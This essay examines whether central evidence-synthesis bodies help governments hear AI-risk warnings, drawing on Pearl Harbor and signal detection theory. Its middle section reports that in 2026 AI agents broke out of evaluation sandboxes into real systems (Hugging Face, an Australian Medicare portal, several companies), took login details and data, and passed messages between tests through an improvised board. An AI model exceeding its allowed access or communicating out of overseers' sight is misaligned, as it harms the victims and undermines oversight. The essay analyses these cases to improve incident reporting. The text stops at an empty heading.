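# Central bodies for combining evidence of AI risk, and whether they help governments hear warnings

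## What evidence synthesis bodies do and which failure they are meant to fix

An evidence synthesis body is a standing organisation that gathers others' findings and issues one assessment for decision-makers. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate research for the world's governments since 1988. Governments and the United Nations have since set up comparable bodies for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where the evidence is scattered. Companies and outside evaluators each hold their own test results, academics publish some of what they find, and government agencies keep part of what they know secret. Supporters expect a central assessment to get warnings heard, while sceptics think it will add another office that can delay, soften or shelve them.

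### Scattered clues at Pearl Harbor

The idea that a government needs one place to combine warnings owes much to the Japanese attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. American codebreakers were already reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, yet the attack took the defenders by surprise. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter reconstructed events as the participants had seen them. She found that several agencies held relevant information, but nobody at the centre had combined it. Bureaucratic routine delayed some of it, secrecy rules kept some from being shared, and some was lost among signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia.

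Congress investigated the attack, and *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a memorandum from the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, sorts the findings clue by clue. In mid-November, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report on the ships in harbour at least twice a week. Washington translated the message on 3 December and sent nothing about it to Hawaii. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) lists Tokyo's interest in the exact position of the ships among the things that might have led the commanders in Hawaii to suspect an attack.

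Those commanders also kept things from each other. Between 3 and 6 December Admiral Husband Kimmel, who led the fleet, learned four times that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, which almost every expert witness took as a sign of war. He did not think it vital and did not tell Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii. Short said afterwards that no other news would have affected him more. (His staff had heard it from Navy and FBI contacts, but whether they told him remained in dispute.) Each man also relied on a precaution the other had not taken. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the Army would have its fighters, guns and aircraft warning service on alert. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling included contingencies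 that everyone leaves to somebody else among the causes of surprise.

Wohlstetter described the difficulty in terms of signals, which are evidence of a real danger, and noise, which is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. She argued that the United States had the relevant material but missed the attack on Pearl Harbor because of "a plethora" of irrelevant material (reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Clues that now look unmistakable were ambiguous in December 1941, and a good deal of evidence supported each of the wrong readings. Critics have since objected that the decisive evidence was never in readable form. Even if Wohlstetter was right, her thesis supports a central office less than people tend to think, because an office that receives every signal also receives all the noise, and its staff must still tell them apart.

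A warning is fragmented when different people or organisations hold pieces of it and nobody sees them together. The obvious cure is fusion, which means combining reports from several sources into one judgement. Fusion does not necessarily reduce filtering, which is the loss, softening, delay or withholding of information as it passes through an organisation. According to a U.S. Navy history, Washington's policy after July 1941 was to send Admiral Kimmel in Hawaii nothing taken directly from MAGIC, the decrypted Japanese messages. William Friedman, who worked in the Army's codebreaking service, gave the reason as he understood it in *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?*: Oahu had thousands of Japanese nationals, some of them presumably spies, and Tokyo would change its codes if it learned that the Americans were reading them. The reason was defensible, but it meant that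 the people with the fullest picture were withholding information.

### Missing evidence, fragmentation and disregard

A warning can fail because nobody had the evidence. Friedman made this argument about MAGIC in *The Real Essence of the Problem*. If the civilian members of the Japanese cabinet were telling the truth when they said they had not known of the plan to attack Pearl Harbor, then messages to and from the Foreign Ministry could not have contained it, and nobody in Washington could have learned the time and place of the attack from them, however well they combined the messages. Japanese naval messages were more revealing, but *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), a history for the National Security Agency, records that the Americans did not translate them until 1945. An untranslated intercept is, for practical purposes, missing evidence. Friedman described a few dozen people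 in Washington trying to keep up with the message centres of every Japanese embassy and consulate, with only a handful of them able to translate Japanese and some of the raw traffic arriving by post.

Fragmentation is a different failure, in which somebody has each piece of evidence but nobody puts the pieces together. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, General Hayes Kroner headed the intelligence branch of the Army's Military Intelligence Division. He testified that he was never allowed to see MAGIC, the decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, although one of his own subordinates delivered it to the authorised readers. Two admirals in Washington, Harold Stark and Richmond Turner, thought that the fleet in Hawaii was receiving MAGIC, and neither checked in more than six months. On the day of the attack, the Army's radar unit tracked the departing aircraft north, where the Navy needed to look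 for the Japanese carriers. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, said that he did not hear of this for two days.

Then there is disregard, in which decision-makers have the combined evidence and do nothing adequate with it. Pearl Harbor offers no pure case, since nobody had written a combined assessment for the commanders to ignore, but parts of the story come close:

- Washington sent warnings to Hawaii on 24, 27 and 29 November that drew at least partly on decoded messages.
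- Kimmel knew that his intelligence officer had no reliable information on four Japanese carriers, and he accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters.
- On the evening of 6 December an intelligence officer showed Short the FBI's transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked about aircraft, searchlights and ships at Honolulu. Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the officer was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

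The congressional committee decided that the two commanders had enough information to judge their situation correctly, and it was unsure what they would have done with the information they lacked. Friedman drew a similar lesson from the Philippines, where the Navy had a MAGIC decoding machine but General Douglas MacArthur's aircraft were still caught on the ground hours after he heard about Pearl Harbor.

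A central body directly addresses only fragmentation. It can help indirectly with missing evidence by telling collectors what to look for. In 1941, for example, nobody had prioritised decoding Honolulu's messages, and an office that could see all the evidence might have done so. A well-respected body can also make it more embarrassing to disregard evidence. But both effects depend on what other people then do. A government could build an excellent synthesis body and be no better warned if its main problem is that nobody has tested an AI model for some dangerous behaviour, or that ministers do not want to hear about it.

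### What sets a synthesis body apart

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of institutions that synthesise scientific evidence for policymakers without prescribing policy. Its earliest full example is the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which dates from 1955. Scientists from 31 member states evaluate others' findings on radiation and its risks. The committee sets no standards, but other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its work to shape theirs.

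A regulator, by contrast, makes or enforces rules, as the European Commission's AI Office does under the AI Act. A testing laboratory produces new findings. For example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, gives AI models tasks and measures which ones they complete. An incident database records individual events and leaves the overall judgement to its readers. An advisory committee gives a client its members' own opinions, often including what the client should do, and need not review the evidence systematically first.

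Hardly any organisation keeps to one of these roles. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself and has also provided the secretariat for an international review of other people's findings. Intelligence agencies both collect secret information and assess it. An organisation's mix of roles affects its warnings. A laboratory that depends on companies for early access to their models has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, while a panel that reads only public research can speak more freely but knows less.

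### How to tell whether anyone heard

"Being heard" is too vague to test. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask why officials notice and accept some warnings about coming wars but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Their question separates noticing a warning from believing it and acting on it. Research on public emergencies makes similar distinctions. Campaign Strategy Newsletter's *Climate Change, Warnings And The Car Alarm Problem* (2009) summarises work by Dennis Mileti (the newsletter prints "Loreti") and Lori Peek on warnings about nuclear power stations. In that work, people hear a warning, perceive it, understand it, believe it and apply it to themselves. For officials, four steps leave evidence that an outsider can look for.

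- **Received.** The warning reached a particular decision-maker in time to matter. Briefing records and distribution lists can show this, if they exist. In 1941 readers did not initial the MAGIC messages, and the committee could not establish for certain who had seen which.
- **Understood.** The recipient can state what the danger is, how likely it is and how sure the authors are. The Navy Department passed on the news about the burning of codes without interpreting it, because it took for granted that Kimmel would see what it meant.
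- **Believed.** The recipient's own estimate of the danger moves. Surveys, experiments and private papers can reveal this, though public statements are a poor guide.
- **Acted on.** The recipient does something that they would not otherwise have done, such as moving money, issuing an order or changing a law.

The last step is the easiest to observe but the hardest to interpret, because an official may believe a warning and reasonably decide that the available responses cost too much, or may act for unrelated reasons. A warning can also pass all four steps and still be a false alarm, meaning that the danger it describes does not exist. A body can reduce false alarms by raising its warning threshold, the strength of evidence it requires before it issues a warning, but it will then have more misses, which are real dangers it does not warn about. Signal detection theory describes this tradeoff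 formally. A failure at any step may also be the fault of the people giving the warning, as PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) argues about experts on war and disease.

The audience also matters. The executive can act fastest and can read secret material. A legislature controls laws and budgets but may see only an edited version. Other governments will want to know who wrote the assessment and whose interests it serves, and the public can use only published material. A warning that a president reads in full may never reach any of the other audiences. Getting 190 governments to accept a warning may mean removing the sentence that mattered most to one of them.

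### The case for a central body, and the case against

The congressional committee of 1946 wanted centralised responsibility for intelligence "to avoid the pitfalls of divided responsibility", and the argument largely applies to AI too. Several weak clues can add up to a strong warning, but only for someone who sees them all. A body assigned to collect them cannot assume that someone else is doing it. Ministers do not have time to read hundreds of technical papers, and when experts appear to disagree, a minister can always find one who advises delay. A joint assessment removes that excuse. Velasco and colleagues credit the IPCC with this kind of success. Its summaries have the agreement of 195 governments, and its assessments were the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement on climate change.

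However, every office between the evidence and the decision is another place where evidence can be filtered out. Authors who must agree on one text may settle on what the most cautious of them will sign. They also pass on conclusions without the evidence and doubts behind them, which the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption. Readers then cannot tell a firm finding from a fragile compromise. If the central body is wrong, everyone who relies on it will be wrong too. Velasco and colleagues concede that the governments' role in the IPCC slows its summaries and may soften them, and they think AI needs faster reporting than traditional panels have provided. Delay does more harm when the danger develops quickly. Governments must then either act early on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late, which the International AI Safety Report calls the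 evidence dilemma. Even the committee of 1946 added that no system of coordination could make up for a lack of alertness and imagination.

Settling either case requires evidence from real bodies, and several have a record. The CIA, which Congress created in 1947, was the main American answer to Pearl Harbor, and the US intelligence agencies now issue joint judgements, with recorded dissents, as National Intelligence Estimates. Israel did the opposite after the surprise attack of October 1973 and spread assessment over competing agencies. In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress put a Director of National Intelligence over the American agencies and gave the National Counterterrorism Center a basis in law. Governments must agree on every sentence of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, a procedure known as line-by-line approval. The International AI Safety Report, which grew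 out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, is a review of research on the risks of advanced AI by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must report every year on the technology's risks, opportunities and impacts. Britain's AI Security Institute was the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and reports on their risks. Its American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

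## Who knew what, and when, about AI agents reaching outside systems in 2026

In 2026 four companies learned that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Most of the break-ins happened during safety tests, when the companies or their contractors gave the agents hacking exercises to measure what they could do. The cases came to light over about ten weeks, and several had a common cause. They are therefore a reasonable test of whether AI warnings fail because evidence is fragmented, because problems are detected late, or because somebody who knows stays silent.

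In the table, "late July" means 21 to 31 July, and a range appears where a company named only a month. Irregular is an Israeli contractor that runs hacking tests for AI developers.

| Case | When it happened | Who first knew | When others heard | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Irregular and the victims, 27 July; public, 30 July | 85–114 to find the earliest case, then 3 to tell the victims and 6 to tell the public |
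| Google's model in three companies' systems | May | Irregular, by late July | Google, late July; public, 18 September | 51–91 until Google heard, then 49–59 until the public did |
| OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | OpenAI, by 12 August | The agency, 10 September; prime minister's office, 19 September | Up to 54 to find it, at least 29 to tell the agency, 9 more to reach the prime minister's office |
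| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | Public, 16 July (the attack) and 21 July (OpenAI's part) | 3–5 to disclose the attack, 7–9 to trace it |
| Runs at Britain's AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | — | Public, 4–5 August | 7–11 |
| Meta's model in a test by Irregular | — | Irregular and Meta, by late July | Public, 5 August | 5–15 from late July |

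### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's cases are the clearest example of late detection. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Staff went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found six that reached real systems, belonging to three organisations. In the most serious case, the model took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

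For about three months, nobody had a warning to pass on because nobody had noticed the evidence in the transcripts. Some of the models' written reasoning even identified the targets as real. This is much closer to the untranslated Japanese naval messages of 1941 than to a warning whose pieces were scattered. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could both have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

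Irregular's test environment should have had no internet access, but did. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the security issues behind Google's case also led to similar incidents with other labs' models. Sabin names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the other companies with breaches in tests that Irregular ran. A source told her outlet, Axios, that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run. The two commanders in Hawaii had similarly misjudged each other's precautions.

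If anyone could have seen the pattern across companies, it was Irregular. But Anthropic says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until the July review, which would mean there was no known evidence to combine before then. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. It isn't clear that Anthropic's message prompted those notifications. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, says Irregular alerted Google after the discovery about Hugging Face. Either way, Irregular, a contractor with four customers, warned the labs within days, as supporters want a central body to do.

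Meta's disclosure followed on 5 August. Meta said its model had not escaped a secure testing space or carried out an advanced cyberattack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

The runs at Britain's AI Security Institute began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The public warning about one company's agents evidently did not prevent another incident that same week, though this one became public much faster than the spring cases had. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI has said the incidents involving the institute and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Antena 3 lists Hugging Face among the attacks with Irregular at their centre, so not every reader will have known this. A synthesis body could do well at working out which incidents share a cause.

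### Scattered warnings inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face case contains real fragmentation, much of it within a single company. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it while looking for solutions to a hacking evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report from OpenAI give the sequence of earlier signs:

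- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, through which agents in separate tests were communicating, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
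- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. A central desk inside the company that had both the May observation and the June alert might well have kept the evaluations off. But scattered information does not explain everything. The June responders had already connected the alert to the evaluation and the message board, and the run continued on their colleagues' advice, which looks more like disregard. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company both missed warning signs and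 failed to act on them.

A second gap lay between the two companies. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. It also matters for the design of a central body, because two summaries that each reported a security incident in July would not have revealed the link, which the companies found by matching specific credentials.

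The account of who inside OpenAI knew what rests largely on the company's word, because the outside investigation did not cover May and June, when staff missed signs of the agents' behaviour. METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out that investigation. Under the terms reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company asked the investigators to look only at that week. One reader, commenting on the forum version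 of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted the law to force companies to accept investigators after serious incidents if they would not grant full access voluntarily.

### Companies and officials who knew and waited

The Medicare case combines all three kinds of delay. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released by a minister on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next.

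OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions" of runs. The breach had gone undetected for up to 54 days. The company took at least another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The same post cites a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and that Altman did not mention the breach.

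Checking the facts first prevents false alarms and justifies some delay, but it doesn't explain 29 days very well. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings the day after it made the connection, and corrected and extended them later.

The warning was then delayed again inside the Australian government. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the national signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The minister's written briefing on 18 September gave the same rating. Within days the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. The rating may have been fair by the usual standards for a data breach, since nobody had lost personal information, but it did not reflect the unusual fact that an AI agent had broken into a government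 system while doing research.

Australia had a suitable central body in its own AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier in the year. But Services Australia had not contacted it by 19 September, nine days after the email, when someone in the minister's office asked whether it had. The agency's head of security answered that his team had concentrated on the technical problem. The minister's representative suggested briefing the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The officials with the evidence did not think of the institute until they considered how the delay would look. The security chief had also told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent.

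Google's delay was more deliberate. Irregular told it about the May break-ins in late July, but it confirmed them publicly only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat, Google explained the delay by saying that its safety checks had worked as intended, because the model stopped itself in all three cases. Google also says that it contacted the three companies, and a spokesperson said that it notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The people who had to fix their systems therefore heard about the break-ins, but the public and anyone trying to judge how common such incidents were did not. In August an outsider would have counted three companies with this problem when there were four.

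### What a central body could have joined up

Most of the longest delays came before anyone knew there was an incident to report, so a central body could have shortened them only by getting people to look for incidents. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted such searches without a central body. Anthropic was searching its records two days later, and Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers quickly found incidents they had not previously discovered or disclosed. A central body could have asked every developer to search at the same time and set a deadline for their answers.

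It is less certain that an office would have prompted the search any earlier. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's report was a kind of evidence synthesis, but Anthropic says it went back through its old test runs because of the attack on Hugging Face.

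A body that relied on public information would have learned of the incidents no sooner than the newspapers did. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that works from news reports. Its entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), is dated 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, although the first was in April. With a right to company records, the monitor's staff could have learned of Google's cases about seven weeks before the public did, and of the Medicare breach in August. They could also have asked Irregular for a list of affected customers. But to catch the signs at OpenAI in May and June, they would have needed internal security alerts that OpenAI's own incident leaders had not put together.

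The reporting laws in force gave nobody that kind of access. California has required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials decided the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, whose rules do not require an independent outside investigation. American officials who wanted more had to ask for it, as fifteen state attorneys general did, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*. Bills in Congress that would make incident reporting compulsory had not become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

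New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has happened, or knows facts that make it reasonable to believe so. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August, some 26 days before it wrote to Australia. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and the report would have reached the Australian government only if someone in New York had passed it on.

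It is also doubtful that the Act would have covered the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and a "catastrophic risk" involves more than fifty people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage. The 2026 cases seem too small to meet either definition. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes guidance that makes these summaries quarterly. They might have been a better way to report something like OpenAI's May observation, if the company had recognised its importance. New York's public records law does not cover the incident reports, so the state could hold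 a warning that other governments and the public never see.

Australia's government also plans new legislation. Its assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, said that incident reports must be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not been, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster ABC. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more early signs, but also many irrelevant reports. Six of the runs Anthropic reviewed were bad, about one in 23,500, and the reviewers knew what they were looking for.

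Even a central body with a strong right to see developers' records would miss some evidence. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. A developer has no test transcripts or security alerts from a model running on someone else's computer, so the body would have to get that evidence from academics, security firms and victims.

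## What theory predicts about combining and filtering warnings

A central body strengthens the evidence for a warning by combining weak reports, but passing the result through more people usually weakens it. Psychologists and economists have modelled both effects, and their models are simple enough to roughly estimate the size of each.

### Sensitivity and the warning threshold

*Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) traces signal detection theory to the military problem of spotting aircraft by radar. An operator who sees a blip must decide whether it is an aircraft or clutter. The operator's hit rate is the share of real aircraft he reports, and his false-alarm rate is the share of clutter blips he reports as aircraft.

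The theory treats the strength of the evidence as a score, such as an analyst's rating of how worrying a new AI model's test results look. The scores of harmless models vary because tests are imperfect. The scores of dangerous models vary just as much but are higher on average, and the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. If d′ is zero, the score is useless. If d′ is 0.5, a randomly chosen dangerous model will outscore a randomly chosen harmless one about 64% of the time, only a little better than a coin toss.

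The warning threshold is the score at which the analyst issues a warning. Moving it trades misses against false alarms but doesn't make the analyst better at telling dangerous models from harmless ones. McClelland therefore wants agencies to measure that ability, called sensitivity, separately from the threshold. A rise in an agency's hit rate, the share of dangers it catches, doesn't by itself show that its sensitivity has improved, because the agency may just be warning more often.

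If scores follow a bell curve, d′ and the threshold determine the hit rate. To hold false alarms to 5%, the analyst must set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average harmless score. If d′ is 0.5, the average dangerous model scores only 0.5 standard deviations above the average harmless one, so the threshold is still 1.145 standard deviations above the dangerous average. About 13% of dangerous models score that high, and the analyst misses the other seven in eight.

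### What nine weak sources are worth together

Suppose a central body adds up the scores from nine such sources, each with a d′ of 0.5. A real danger raises each score by 0.5 standard deviations on average, so it raises the total by 4.5. If the sources' errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is only three times that of a single score. Dividing 4.5 by 3 gives a pooled d′ of 1.5. In general, pooling n equally good, independent reports multiplies d′ by √n. With false alarms still at 5%, the central body catches about 44% of real dangers, compared with 13% for one source.

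The errors cancel only if the sources make different mistakes. If several evaluators all rely on data from the same developer, for example, they will share any flaw in it. The correlation ρ measures how far errors go together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when every source makes the same error. If every pair of sources has the same correlation, the formula becomes:

pooled d′ = single-source d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

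A correlation of 0.3 reduces the multiplier for nine sources from 3 to about 1.6, and the body then catches only 20% of dangers. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, in this case fewer than three. Adding more sources with the same correlation hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent sources and catch 23% of dangers. A body should therefore look for a source with different blind spots before adding a tenth source of the usual kind.

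The table compares several arrangements. Its last column assumes that one case in a hundred is really dangerous.

| Arrangement | False-alarm rate | Real dangers caught | Warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 5% | 13% | 1 in 40 |
| Nine pooled, independent | 5% | 44% | 1 in 12 |
| Nine pooled, correlation 0.3 | 5% | 20% | 1 in 25 |
| Nine pooled, independent, strict threshold | 1% | 20% | 1 in 6 |
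| Nine separate alarms, any of which counts | 37% | 70% | 1 in 53 |
| Nine pooled, independent, loose threshold | 37% | 88% | 1 in 43 |

The threshold for issuing a warning matters as much as pooling the evidence. If the pooled body accepts a false-alarm rate of only 1%, it loses about three-quarters of what it gained over a single source. It might have good reason to be this strict, since even at a 5% rate, eleven of its twelve warnings would be false. But at 1% it would miss four in five dangers, despite having far better evidence than any of its sources.

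The nine separate alarms miss fewer dangers than the pooled body. They catch 70% of dangers because each source can raise an alarm on its own, but they also give false alarms in 37% of harmless cases. A pooled body with the same false-alarm rate would catch 88% of dangers. Pooling therefore catches more dangers if the false-alarm rate stays the same, but it probably won't. A government that replaces nine offices that warn readily with one cautious office may be better informed and still receive fewer true warnings.

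The calculation also assumes that the sources are equally good. Suppose one source has a d′ of 1.5 and the other eight provide only noise. On its own, the good source catches 44% of dangers at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the central body gives all nine equal weight, the pooled d′ falls to 0.5 and the body catches only 13%. Proper weighting avoids this loss, but the staff must know beforehand which source to trust. Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor suggests this is hard, because the useless clues looked as good as the useful ones.

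### Screens in a row and screens side by side

In these examples the central body sees everyone's full evidence, but in most organisations a warning must get past people who decide whether to send it on. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways of arranging such people. In a hierarchy, a proposal needs the approval of one office after another. In a polyarchy, any one of several offices can accept it independently. The paper is about business projects, but the same arithmetic applies to warnings.

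Suppose that each office passes on 80% of true warnings and 20% of false ones, and that the offices err independently. Sah and Stiglitz worked with two offices, but the contrast between arrangements is greater with three. If all three must approve a warning in turn, 51% of true warnings and 0.8% of false ones get through. If approval from any one of them is enough, 99% of true warnings and 49% of false ones get through, even though the staff are equally competent in both cases. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees to the comparison. A majority vote among the same three offices would pass 90% of true warnings and 10% of false ones.

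A text that needs unanimous agreement resembles a very long hierarchy. If each of 195 governments had a 1% chance of blocking a true sentence, independently of the others, only about 14% of true sentences would survive. This is not a realistic estimate, because governments object in blocs and often reword a sentence rather than delete it. Still, slight caution from each participant could make the final text very cautious.

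Neither a polyarchy nor a hierarchy is always better. With two offices, the arrangements differ only when the offices disagree about a warning, because a polyarchy then acts and a hierarchy doesn't. In the 80/20 example, the offices disagree on 32% of true warnings and 32% of false ones, so their disagreement isn't evidence of whether a warning is true. The right choice then depends on how common real dangers are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one warning in a hundred is true, acting on the disputed ones is worthwhile only if heeding a true warning prevents more than 99 times the harm a false alarm causes. A possible catastrophe might meet that test, but a minor data breach probably wouldn't.

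People also adjust to the system they work in. Sah and Stiglitz found that decision-makers in a polyarchy set stricter standards, because nobody will recheck what they accept and some of what reaches them has already been rejected elsewhere. An office low in a hierarchy can be more lenient, because somebody above will check what it accepts. These adjustments narrow the gap between the two systems and can reverse their ranking. In one worked example, with equal gains and losses from good and bad projects, the polyarchy did better when fewer than half of the projects were good, whereas under fixed standards a poor mix of projects had favoured the hierarchy. Most warnings are presumably false, so this result favours parallel channels. However, it assumes that every office tries to make the best decision, and an official may prefer the decision that is easiest to defend.

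### Passing on the verdict without the evidence

Offices in the Sah and Stiglitz model pass on only a yes or a no. This is an extreme form of the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described in *Organizations* (1958), in which people pass on a conclusion without its evidence. The recipient cannot easily check the reasoning and must trust the sender. This gives the person who summarises a good deal of power, often without anyone deciding to grant it. The "low" rating in the Australian minister's briefing on the Medicare breach was a summary of this kind.

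An organisation can miss many more dangers when its offices pass on only their verdicts instead of their full scores. The three offices in the 80/20 example each have a d′ of about 1.7. In a row, with each passing on only its verdict, they let through 51% of true warnings and 0.8% of false ones. If they sent their full scores to one reader who pooled them and kept false alarms at 0.8%, that reader would catch about 69% of the dangers without new evidence or greater skill.

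In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about degraded reports. One report is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the original alone, by deleting or blurring parts of it or adding random errors. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, a decision-maker who handles probabilities correctly can never expect to do better with the garbled report than with the original, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever decision they face. Anyone who holds the original could garble it themselves and act on the result, so holding it cannot leave them worse off.

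Although people sometimes use Blackwell's theorem as an argument against central summaries, it implies that a minister who would otherwise have seen only one agency's report can gain from a synthesis. A synthesis of nine reports is not a garbling of any one of them, because it contains information from the other eight. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the theorem's converse, which is that if one report is not a garbling of another, it is more useful than the other for at least one decision. The synthesis is at best a garbling of all nine reports together, so only an ideal minister who would have read all nine has nothing to gain from it.

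The theorem does count against a body that only issues a warning or stays silent. The pooled body with the strict threshold catches 20% of dangers. A minister considering a drastic measure, such as halting a product's release, may want a threshold that strict. Another may be considering a minor measure, such as asking a company for its logs, and would accept 5% false alarms. With the underlying score or an honest probability, the second minister could catch 44% of dangers. If the body gives both ministers only the same verdict, it imposes a threshold that the second would have rejected.

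### Why a busy official may still want the summary

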